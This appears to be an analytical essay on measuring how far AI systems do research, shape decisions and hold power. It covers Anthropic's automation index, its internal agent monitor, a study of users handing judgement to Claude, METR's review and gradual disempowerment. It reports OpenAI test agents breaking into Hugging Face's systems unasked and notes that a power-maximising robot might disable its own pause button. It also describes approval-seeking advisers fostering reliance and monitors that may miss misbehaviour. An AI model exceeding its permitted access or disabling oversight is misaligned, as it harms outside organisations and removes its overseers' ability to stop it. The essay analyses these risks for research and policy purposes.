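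### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Its prototype R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automated each one.

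| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help, such as looking things up | |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives | |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | About two-thirds |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | 26% |
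| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

At level 4, a person still supervises, corrects the work and approves the result, so "leads" doesn't mean that Claude decides what Anthropic researches. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share at this level was under 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March, which is consistent with Mint's figure.

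Anthropic used its own models to rate its work from internal records, including Slack messages. If a Claude model overestimated the work of other Claude models, the result would be too high. A consistent bias would affect the 26 per cent figure more than the rise, but if Anthropic used a newer model for the later ratings, a change in rating standards could look like a change in the work. As with V-Dem's vignettes, rating a fixed set of old work records again in each round would reveal this drift.

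The sharp boundary between levels 3 and 4 can also exaggerate a trend. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a small improvement could have moved a quarter of the work across that boundary. Epoch AI also calls its ratings quite subjective. The rise from almost nothing to 26 per cent is still too large to dismiss, but Claude's importance to the research need not have grown in the same proportion.

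The index is only indirect evidence about power, and it may be most useful for tracking how much a company still needs its staff. OpenAI's employees helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 because the company could hardly have continued without them. If AI systems led most of a developer's research, a similar revolt might have much less effect, and the developer's leaders would face one fewer check on their power. The index would need to identify which tasks still depend on people, because a small group that controls an essential step can have bargaining power greater than its share of the work.

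Anthropic also published figures on supervision. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or just over 21,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most urgent cases to people.

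The block rate is as ambiguous as the 980 approvals. It could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour, and only planting cases of bad behaviour would show how much it misses. At this scale, people can review only a tiny sample of what the agents do, so the company's control depends on how well the automatic systems choose that sample.

### Why shares of code can't be ranked

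Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into its software in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. These figures cannot be used to compare directly how much work each company handed to AI, because the statements are 19 months apart, a long time in this field, and "merged" and "new" code may not be the same thing.

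One day's work can show how much the definition matters. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 lines of code. An engineer deletes 400, rewrites parts of another 200, leaves the remaining 400 untouched, and adds 200 lines of her own. The company merges the resulting 800 lines.

| Definition of the AI's share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All lines written that day | 1,000 / 1,200 | 83% |
| Merged lines that began as AI output | 600 / 800 | 75% |
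| Merged lines that nobody edited | 400 / 800 | 50% |

Companies could also differ in whether they count tests, copied code and files that ordinary software generates automatically. To compare two companies fairly, a researcher would have to apply the same definition to both companies' records for the same month.

None of these definitions would show who decided what to build. An engineer who specifies a feature in detail and has Claude write all of it has kept more control than one who writes half the code for a feature that Claude proposed. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. That gives the company a reason to automate review too, which could affect human control more than a further rise in the share of code Claude writes.

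### Judgements that users hand to Claude

Records of coding cover a narrow part of life. For personal decisions, the largest study is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer service, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The study looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken a person's control over their own judgement:

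- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong, or whether somebody is a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

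A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for harm in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the potential was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
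|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Although the rates are low, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

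Some users returned to say they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues summarise their reactions with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who regret a message probably never tell the chatbot, so the rate of actual harm could be considerably higher than the rate in the table.

The classifier could also overcount severe cases. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. Because severe cases are so rare, even a few false alarms could noticeably raise the measured rate. Wrongly labelling one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would add about 0.05 percentage points, which is about two-thirds of the figure for reality distortion.

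Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so a developer that judged its product by satisfaction could miss the problem or make it worse. The share of rated conversations with such potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

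Asking for advice doesn't in itself disempower anyone. A patient who follows a doctor's recommendation may be acting as she wants to. The study is also weak evidence of Anthropic's power over users, because nothing in it suggests that the company wanted people to send messages they would regret. But the study does show that some people hand over decisions that matter a great deal to them, and that a developer can detect this on a large scale.

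### Government decisions

There is very little comparable evidence from governments. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. A speech can influence a vote, but the MP still casts it, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether the AI suggested the argument or only edited the prose. The 1.5 million conversations came from a consumer service, so the sample would exclude officials who used Claude through a department's own contract.

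A useful government record would include the decision, the model's recommendation, the official's first view and the final outcome. A benefits office could ask officials to record a provisional decision on a random tenth of cases before they see the model's advice. If they provisionally refuse 20 per cent of these claims but refuse 30 per cent after seeing the advice, it has changed at least one decision in ten. The office would need to know who chose the model's rules before attributing this power to the model's developer.

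### Who gets to see the records

Anthropic produced nearly all of these figures from records that outsiders can't inspect, and it decided what to measure, when to publish and what to leave out. Other developers may have similar records but publish less, so the amount of evidence about Anthropic partly reflects its willingness to release it. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measures using a public method. OpenAI has said it will regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, which would also be self-reporting.

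The most extensive outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

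In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's view that people remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant. That view supports the automation index's finding that Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously.

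METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have established this from public documents, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to internal data.

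However, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason to keep the details from competitors, but it is much weaker when applied to a regulator bound by confidentiality.

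METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. It can see a company's internal data only if invited, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it again. Still, METR has used non-public evidence from Anthropic in more than one review, including the earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of the company's February 2026 risk report.

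Anthropic has also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. These evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from this plan, so it isn't evidence that the embedded evaluators have started work. The evaluators' value will depend heavily on whether they can choose which records to examine and publish findings the company dislikes.

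More access won't settle every disagreement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for better access to indicators of automation but warns that new data may not reconcile experts who start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

Researchers outside the companies can get much less data. Anthropic lets anyone download the dataset behind its Economic Index, which covers Claude's use by country, US state and occupation. But to learn whether people accepted Claude's advice, a researcher would need conversations that users reasonably expect to remain private.

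Outsiders could study usage records without seeing the conversations if they wrote the questions and the company ran them on its own records, returning only totals. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, so OpenAI or Google could apply the same test to its own users without releasing any conversations. An auditor would still have to check that the company ran the prompts on a fair sample. The researcher access that the EU's Digital Services Act will require for ChatGPT could eventually give outsiders more leverage, because it won't depend on an invitation from OpenAI.

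## Measuring power when a system makes the decision

Usage records can show that an official approved an AI system's recommendation within two seconds, but not whose power the approval reflects. The AI Power Disparity Index uses a definition of power that covers only human actors with wants, so an AI system has no power under that definition, however many decisions it makes. Any power must belong to the people who built the system, deployed it or told it what to do.

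Kim and colleagues want their index to help people hold the powerful to account. That is a practical reason to leave systems out, because nobody can fine a model or vote it out of office. Listing a model as the powerful party could also give its developer an excuse to avoid responsibility.

### Whether an AI system can be an actor

*The Digital Gorilla* takes the opposite view and counts some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system is conscious or wants anything. Courts and officials came to treat companies as actors because others had to negotiate with them, regulate them and sue them, not because anybody thought a company had a mind. The paper proposes a similar test for AI. A system is an actor if:

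- others have to organise their behaviour around what it does
- they treat its outputs as decisions that need a response
- they can't easily bypass or override it.

For example, when a fraud detection system flags a payment, the bank freezes the account and the customer has to prove the payment was genuine. A market also changes what people do, but it fails the test because its prices come from many separate participants and nobody can trace them to a single source. An AI system, however, has a particular algorithm and training data, and identifiable outputs that people can contest.

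The test is too broad on its own, since a traffic light would pass all three parts. *The Digital Gorilla* narrows it by listing further qualities, including that even the system's designers can't fully interpret how it works and that institutions come to depend on it.

The result also depends on whose position we consider. In 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled because of Covid-19. The algorithm passes the test for students, who couldn't bypass their grades, but not for ministers, who abandoned it after a public outcry. It had real power over students, but only while the government supported it.

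Researchers can collect data without first settling whether AI systems are actors. For each decision, they can record which system produced it, who wanted that result and who could have prevented it. They need to know who wanted the result to apply Kim and colleagues' definition, and the other two facts to apply the *Digital Gorilla* test. Recording all three also stops a company from using "the AI decided" as a complete answer.

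### One hundred firms and three models

Whether researchers count firms or systems can greatly change a measure of concentration. Suppose 100 equally large firms let AI models decide which job applicants to interview. Sixty use model A, thirty use model B and ten use model C.

| What the researcher counts | Shares | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1% each | 100 | 100 |
| Models | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,600 | 2.2 |
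| Developers, if one company makes A and C | 70%, 30% | 5,800 | 1.7 |

A competition authority looking only at the firms would see an extremely dispersed market. An applicant would face something closer to two employers.

Suppose a good applicant applies to ten firms, of which six use model A, three use model B and one uses model C. Each model wrongly rejects good applicants 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If every firm decided independently with the same error rate, the chance that all ten would reject her would be about one in ten million. With the three models, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 125. If all ten firms used the same model, it would be one in five.

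This example assumes that firms with the same model always reach the same decision. In practice, they may give it different instructions, while different models may make similar mistakes. Researchers can allow for both by measuring how closely the firms' decisions match:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of firms, r is the average correlation between the decisions of two firms, and N is the equivalent number of independent decision-makers.

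| Correlation between firms with the same model | Correlation between firms with different models | Independent decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The first row matches the HHI by model, because about 45 per cent of all pairs of firms share a model. The other rows show that counting models can overstate or understate the problem.

Evidence suggests that different models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several developers may therefore give the 100 firms less variety than they expect.

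Better accuracy doesn't necessarily solve this. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse choices overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. When firms judge separately, one can hire a good candidate that another missed.

Similar decisions aren't always a bad sign, since 100 careful employers would all reject a would-be surgeon with no medical training. Researchers should compare decisions about equally qualified applicants, so that r reflects shared errors or preferences rather than obvious cases. A high correlation would then show that a change to model A's default could affect sixty firms at once, which makes the default worth monitoring, but it wouldn't show that model A's developer has used any power.

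### Tracing a decision to one party's instructions

A single AI decision can reflect choices by a developer, a deployer and a user. Researchers can separate their effects by rerunning the same cases and changing one party's instructions at a time.

Suppose a bank uses a licensed model to assess loans. In the same month, the developer updates the model's default instructions and the bank rewrites its own. Rejections then rise from 200 to 450 per 1,000 applications. A researcher runs 1,000 past applications through the model under every combination of the old and new instructions.

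| Developer's instructions | Bank's instructions | Applications rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 200 |
| New | Old | 260 |
| Old | New | 300 |
| New | New | 450 |

The developer's change alone adds 60 rejections and the bank's alone adds 100. Together they add 250, so 90 of the extra rejections occur only when both changes are in place. For example, the developer might have told the model to treat missing information as a risk, while the bank stopped asking for proof of savings.

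The 90 joint rejections can't be clearly attributed to either party. One convention is to average each party's contribution over both orders in which the changes could have happened, as the Shapley-Shubik index does for voters. The developer's change adds 60 rejections if it comes first and 150 if it comes second, an average of 105. The bank's average is 145. These averages add up to 250, but dividing the joint effect equally is a choice, so researchers should also publish all four results from the table.

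The researcher would also need to run each application several times with nothing changed. If 15 decisions in 1,000 differ between identical runs, a difference of 10 after a change of instructions is very little evidence that the new instructions had an effect.

The loan officer's wording could matter too. Old and new wording for each of the three parties makes eight combinations to test. To study the model itself, the researcher would keep every instruction the same and switch to an earlier version. Any difference beyond chance would come from how the developer trained or built the two versions.

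Like the replay of Grok's instructions, a comparison test identifies a cause but not a motive. If the new model rejects more applicants from one district, the developer's training caused the increase, but the developer may never have noticed it.

### An outcome the developer didn't want

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI hadn't asked for the attack and moved to contain the agents once it found they were probably responsible.

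The definitions of power give different results for this incident. Dahl's 1957 formula ignores intent, and OpenAI's agents wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI hadn't run the test, so the effect was large by that measure. Under the definition in the AI Power Disparity Index, OpenAI exercised no power over Hugging Face, because the outcome didn't match anything it wanted.

Both results are useful if researchers keep them separate. Counting the attack as a successful use of OpenAI's power would imply control that the company evidently lacked, but leaving it out would hide that a developer's systems had seriously affected another organisation. The incident belongs in a separate list of unwanted effects, with a note of who could have stopped it and how long it took to stop. If this list grew while deliberate uses of power stayed the same, developers would be affecting more people without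 becoming better at getting what they wanted.

Responsibility doesn't depend on intention in the same way. A factory owner can be liable for a chemical leak that nobody wanted. Similarly, finding that OpenAI didn't exercise power in the narrow sense wouldn't excuse the company.

Comparison tests are also much harder to use on agents. A researcher can rerun a loan application in seconds, but in an incident like this one, each agent's actions can affect what the others do next, and the target may respond too. Changing one instruction could lead to a completely different series of events. Researchers would need to simulate the whole episode many times, with and without the change, and compare how often an attack occurred.

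### Formal and real authority

Even when a human signs every decision, the AI system's recommendation may settle most of them. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A manager has the right to overrule her subordinate, but if she knows too little to choose between the options, she will usually accept his recommendation as long as their interests are similar enough.

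In their model, the manager learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she isn't:

Real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose a benefits official studies 30 per cent of her cases closely enough to form her own view, and an AI system produces a usable recommendation in 90 per cent of cases. The system's recommendation then settles 63 per cent of her cases (0.7 × 0.9). If her caseload grows until she can study only 10 per cent, the figure rises to 81 per cent, even though neither her legal powers nor the system has changed.

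The official may not have lost anything she cares about, despite this calculation. If she would have agreed with 95 per cent of the recommendations she accepted without study, she would have decided only about 3 per cent of all cases (0.63 × 0.05) differently. But she would have to check a sample to know her rate of agreement, and the claimants may disagree with both her and the system.

Researchers could estimate E by examining officials' provisional decisions or planting faulty recommendations. They would then need to find out who set the rules behind the recommendations. If the department wrote the rules, much of the real authority has moved from individual officials to the department's head office. If the department accepted the developer's defaults, that authority may have moved to the developer.

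Real authority can also grow after a system has passed its first inspection. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. People are free to ignore any one answer, but they may check less and less as they get used to relying on it. A driver who starts by checking the suggested route might, a year later, be unable to find the way alone. The model describes reliance, the share of behaviour that follows the advice, like this:

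next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + c × (1 − reliance)

Here c is how strongly the advice encourages reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. With c at 0.1 and d at 0.05, reliance that starts at 10 per cent rises to 18.5 per cent after one round and about 56 per cent after ten, and it levels off at 67 per cent. An inspector who measured reliance only at the start would miss this increase.

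Oberman shows that an adviser rewarded for users' approval can have an incentive to build this reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the strategy that earns the most approval encourages reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A short trial of a chatbot could therefore miss behaviour that appears in long-term use. Resetting the system's memory often enough removes the incentive, and an externally imposed limit on reliance restricts how much control the person can lose, but neither reverses what has already happened.

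These results are mathematical and don't come from observing real users. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who sees the suggested turn, guesses there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Even with these limits, the practical lesson is that researchers should repeat the tests with planted faults on the same group of people every few months.

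### Counting the outcomes a person can reach

Some measures are based on how many outcomes a person can bring about, so they don't require knowing what each person wants. One of these, empowerment, comes from a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv. It measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach.

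Suppose a benefits claimant can accept a decision, appeal, apply to another office or ask for a caseworker, and each choice leads to a different outcome. Her empowerment is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agency abolishes appeals and sends every office's cases to the same model, two outcomes remain and her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If every choice led to the same outcome, her empowerment would be zero.

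Unreliable procedures also reduce empowerment. If the claimant has two options but the agency carries out the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits, not 1.

Alexander Turner and colleagues define POWER as how well somebody could do, on average, across many goals they might have. Suppose each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, and the person always picks the best available. If they can choose among k outcomes and are certain to get the one they choose, the best one has an average value of k / (k + 1), so four outcomes score 0.80 and two score 0.67.

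The average depends on which goals the researcher includes and how much weight each gets. Oberman objects to this and to the fact that good luck can raise a POWER score. In the example, somebody with only one possible outcome scores 0.50. If every outcome became more pleasant for that person, with values between 0.5 and 1, they would score 0.75, more than somebody with two ordinary outcomes, despite having no choice.

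Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure designed specifically for people who live alongside AI systems:

W = log₂ (V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₙ²)

Each V is the probability that the person could achieve one possible goal if they tried. Somebody who can achieve any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Squaring the probabilities gives less credit for goals that somebody can achieve only sometimes. (The exponent is adjustable, and 2 is the value used in their experiment.)

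The difference matters when choices lead to gambles. In the last row of the table, a person chooses between two lotteries, each with an even chance of two different outcomes.

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four certain outcomes | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| One certain outcome | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
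| Two lotteries with two outcomes each | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0 bits |

Empowerment counts the choice between the two lotteries as a full bit of control. Heitzig and Potham's measure scores it no higher than a single certain outcome, because the person can't rely on any particular result. Their measure seems better suited to a claimant who can choose between two appeal panels but can't predict what either will do.

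Heitzig and Potham also allow for human error. A person with a thousand menu options may choose badly, so adding options can lower the score. When Heitzig and Potham combine different people's scores, they give extra weight to those with the least power. With their recommended setting, giving more options to someone who already has at least two can't make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. An ordinary average, by contrast, could rise if a few executives gained thousands of options while everyone else lost one.

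### Why these measures don't yet work for institutions

So far, Heitzig and Potham have tested their measure in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human, who was behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that a machine can calculate and use the measure in a tiny world with known rules. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs testing in large settings with real people.

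A hospital or a ministry is much harder to model. To calculate any of these measures exactly, researchers would need a list of possible situations, the actions available in each one and the probability of every result. An office described by only 20 yes-or-no features would have more than a million possible situations. Many of the probabilities would depend on the responses of other people, who might behave differently once the office introduced AI.

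The researcher would also have to decide which outcomes count as different. If she split "the claimant receives the benefit" into ten outcomes by day of payment, a claimant who could choose the day would appear to gain more than three bits. If she counted only "paid" and "not paid", the claimant's right to a human explanation would add nothing to his measured power. The formulas don't specify which outcomes to distinguish, so the choice still requires political judgement.

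A high score can also hide a loss of control over the AI itself, since people could have more options but be less able to stop the system that provides them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot told to increase human power might disable its own pause button if it considered itself useful enough. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand.

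For now, the measures could be useful for narrow procedures where researchers can list the options, such as a benefits appeal or a change of software supplier. A falling score would show that people had fewer ways to affect the result, even if nobody had intended that change. The score wouldn't measure their power over the government or the economy as a whole.

### How people could lose power without a developer gaining it

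Most measures of a developer's power are designed to identify somebody who gains as others lose. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without any person or company gaining it. They also published the argument as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when those in charge would rather ignore them. If AI systems can do most of the work better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use them, and each replacement of people with AI weakens that influence a little.

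The effects could then reinforce one another. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI could also give the state more influence over culture and make it harder for citizens to organise. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't. No developer needs to plan this, and a developer's leaders might be unable to stop it without losing to competitors.

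The authors argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough, because the systems could faithfully serve institutions that have stopped serving people. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage, in which people first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams work faster but their members leave value judgements to the AI, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The researchers found this kind of reliance in Claude conversations, but they didn't test whether such teams win customers or contracts.

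*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises the most direct objection, which is that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems did all the work unpaid, the income would go to the owners of the companies and machines. If the systems earned money, governments could tax it. Human customers would also still decide which films, books and ideas made money, even if AI produced most of them.

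That is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it gives little reason to think most people would keep their influence, because few people own much capital. The notes' author accepts this and concludes that convincing versions of the scenario either require AI systems that don't serve human interests or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He or she guesses, without a calculation, that the disempowerment of all humans by well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

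Ownership may also protect less than it seems to. A shareholder who understands none of a company's decisions and accepts every AI recommendation has formal authority but little real authority. The reply in the notes is that owners and presidents could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them, and that only a small number of leaders would need to cooperate. This seems plausible if such advisers exist, but the whole argument then depends on their being truthful.

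*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good. A well-designed system might be less selfish and more competent than a minister, and might carry out voters' wishes more faithfully. Because the handover would be gradual, people would have time to notice problems and respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let the process continue without resisting. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for including feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows or reverses it. Societies have strikes, protests and political movements, and people react to what they expect technology to do as well as to what it has done. The reversal of the UK's grading algorithm is a small example that supports him. However, students and parents could see the grades and knew whom to blame, and people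 might find it much harder to organise against a slow change spread across thousands of offices.

### An indicator of gradual disempowerment

The share of work that AI systems do is a poor indicator of disempowerment, because people can delegate a task and still control the result. Measuring market concentration isn't enough either, because twenty competing developers could all supply systems that make institutions less responsive to the public.

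A better indicator would apply Dahl's M to the public. Researchers would follow councils, benefits offices, hospitals and employers for years and record disputes over their rules. They would compare how often rules changed when most of the people affected wanted the change and when most didn't.

Suppose that in 2027 the institutions change 40 per cent of the rules that most affected people want changed and 10 per cent of the others. The public's M is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the first figure falls to 22 per cent by 2032 and the second stays the same, M falls to 0.12. With 100 rules of each kind in each year, the margin of error on this fall of 0.18 would be about 0.15, so researchers could barely detect it.

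To find out where the influence went, they would estimate M for other groups over the same decisions. The table shows two invented results for 2032.

| Group | M in 2027 | M in 2032 if power has become concentrated | M in 2032 if all groups have lost influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected by the rules | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| AI developers' leaders | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Senior officials and managers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

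The public loses the same amount in both cases. A researcher who measured only developers' power would find a sharp rise in one case and might report good news in the other. The pattern in the last column would be the distinctive sign of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, while the pattern in the column before it would support the view that the real danger is concentration of power among humans.

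A fall in M could have other causes, such as a new government that ignored everybody, so researchers would again need to compare early adopters of AI with similar offices that adopted it later. They would also need surveys from before and after each office introduced AI, because the public's M could look high only because people had stopped asking for changes.

A single average would also be misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but notes that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone had moderate influence or that half the population had none. The paper also treats permanence as a separate condition, because people with little influence today may be able to regain it.

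Researchers could directly test part of an office's ability to take back control from an AI system. Once a year, the office could run a sample of its cases without AI and record whether staff could still decide them, how long it took, and whether staff could change the system's rules afterwards. If deciding the sample took two days one year and three months a few years later, the office would be losing its ability to take back control, even if it had never needed to.

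Measurement has to start before an institution adopts AI. Without earlier records, researchers won't be able to tell whether the public has lost influence over the institution or never had much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking trends over time, but says the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.
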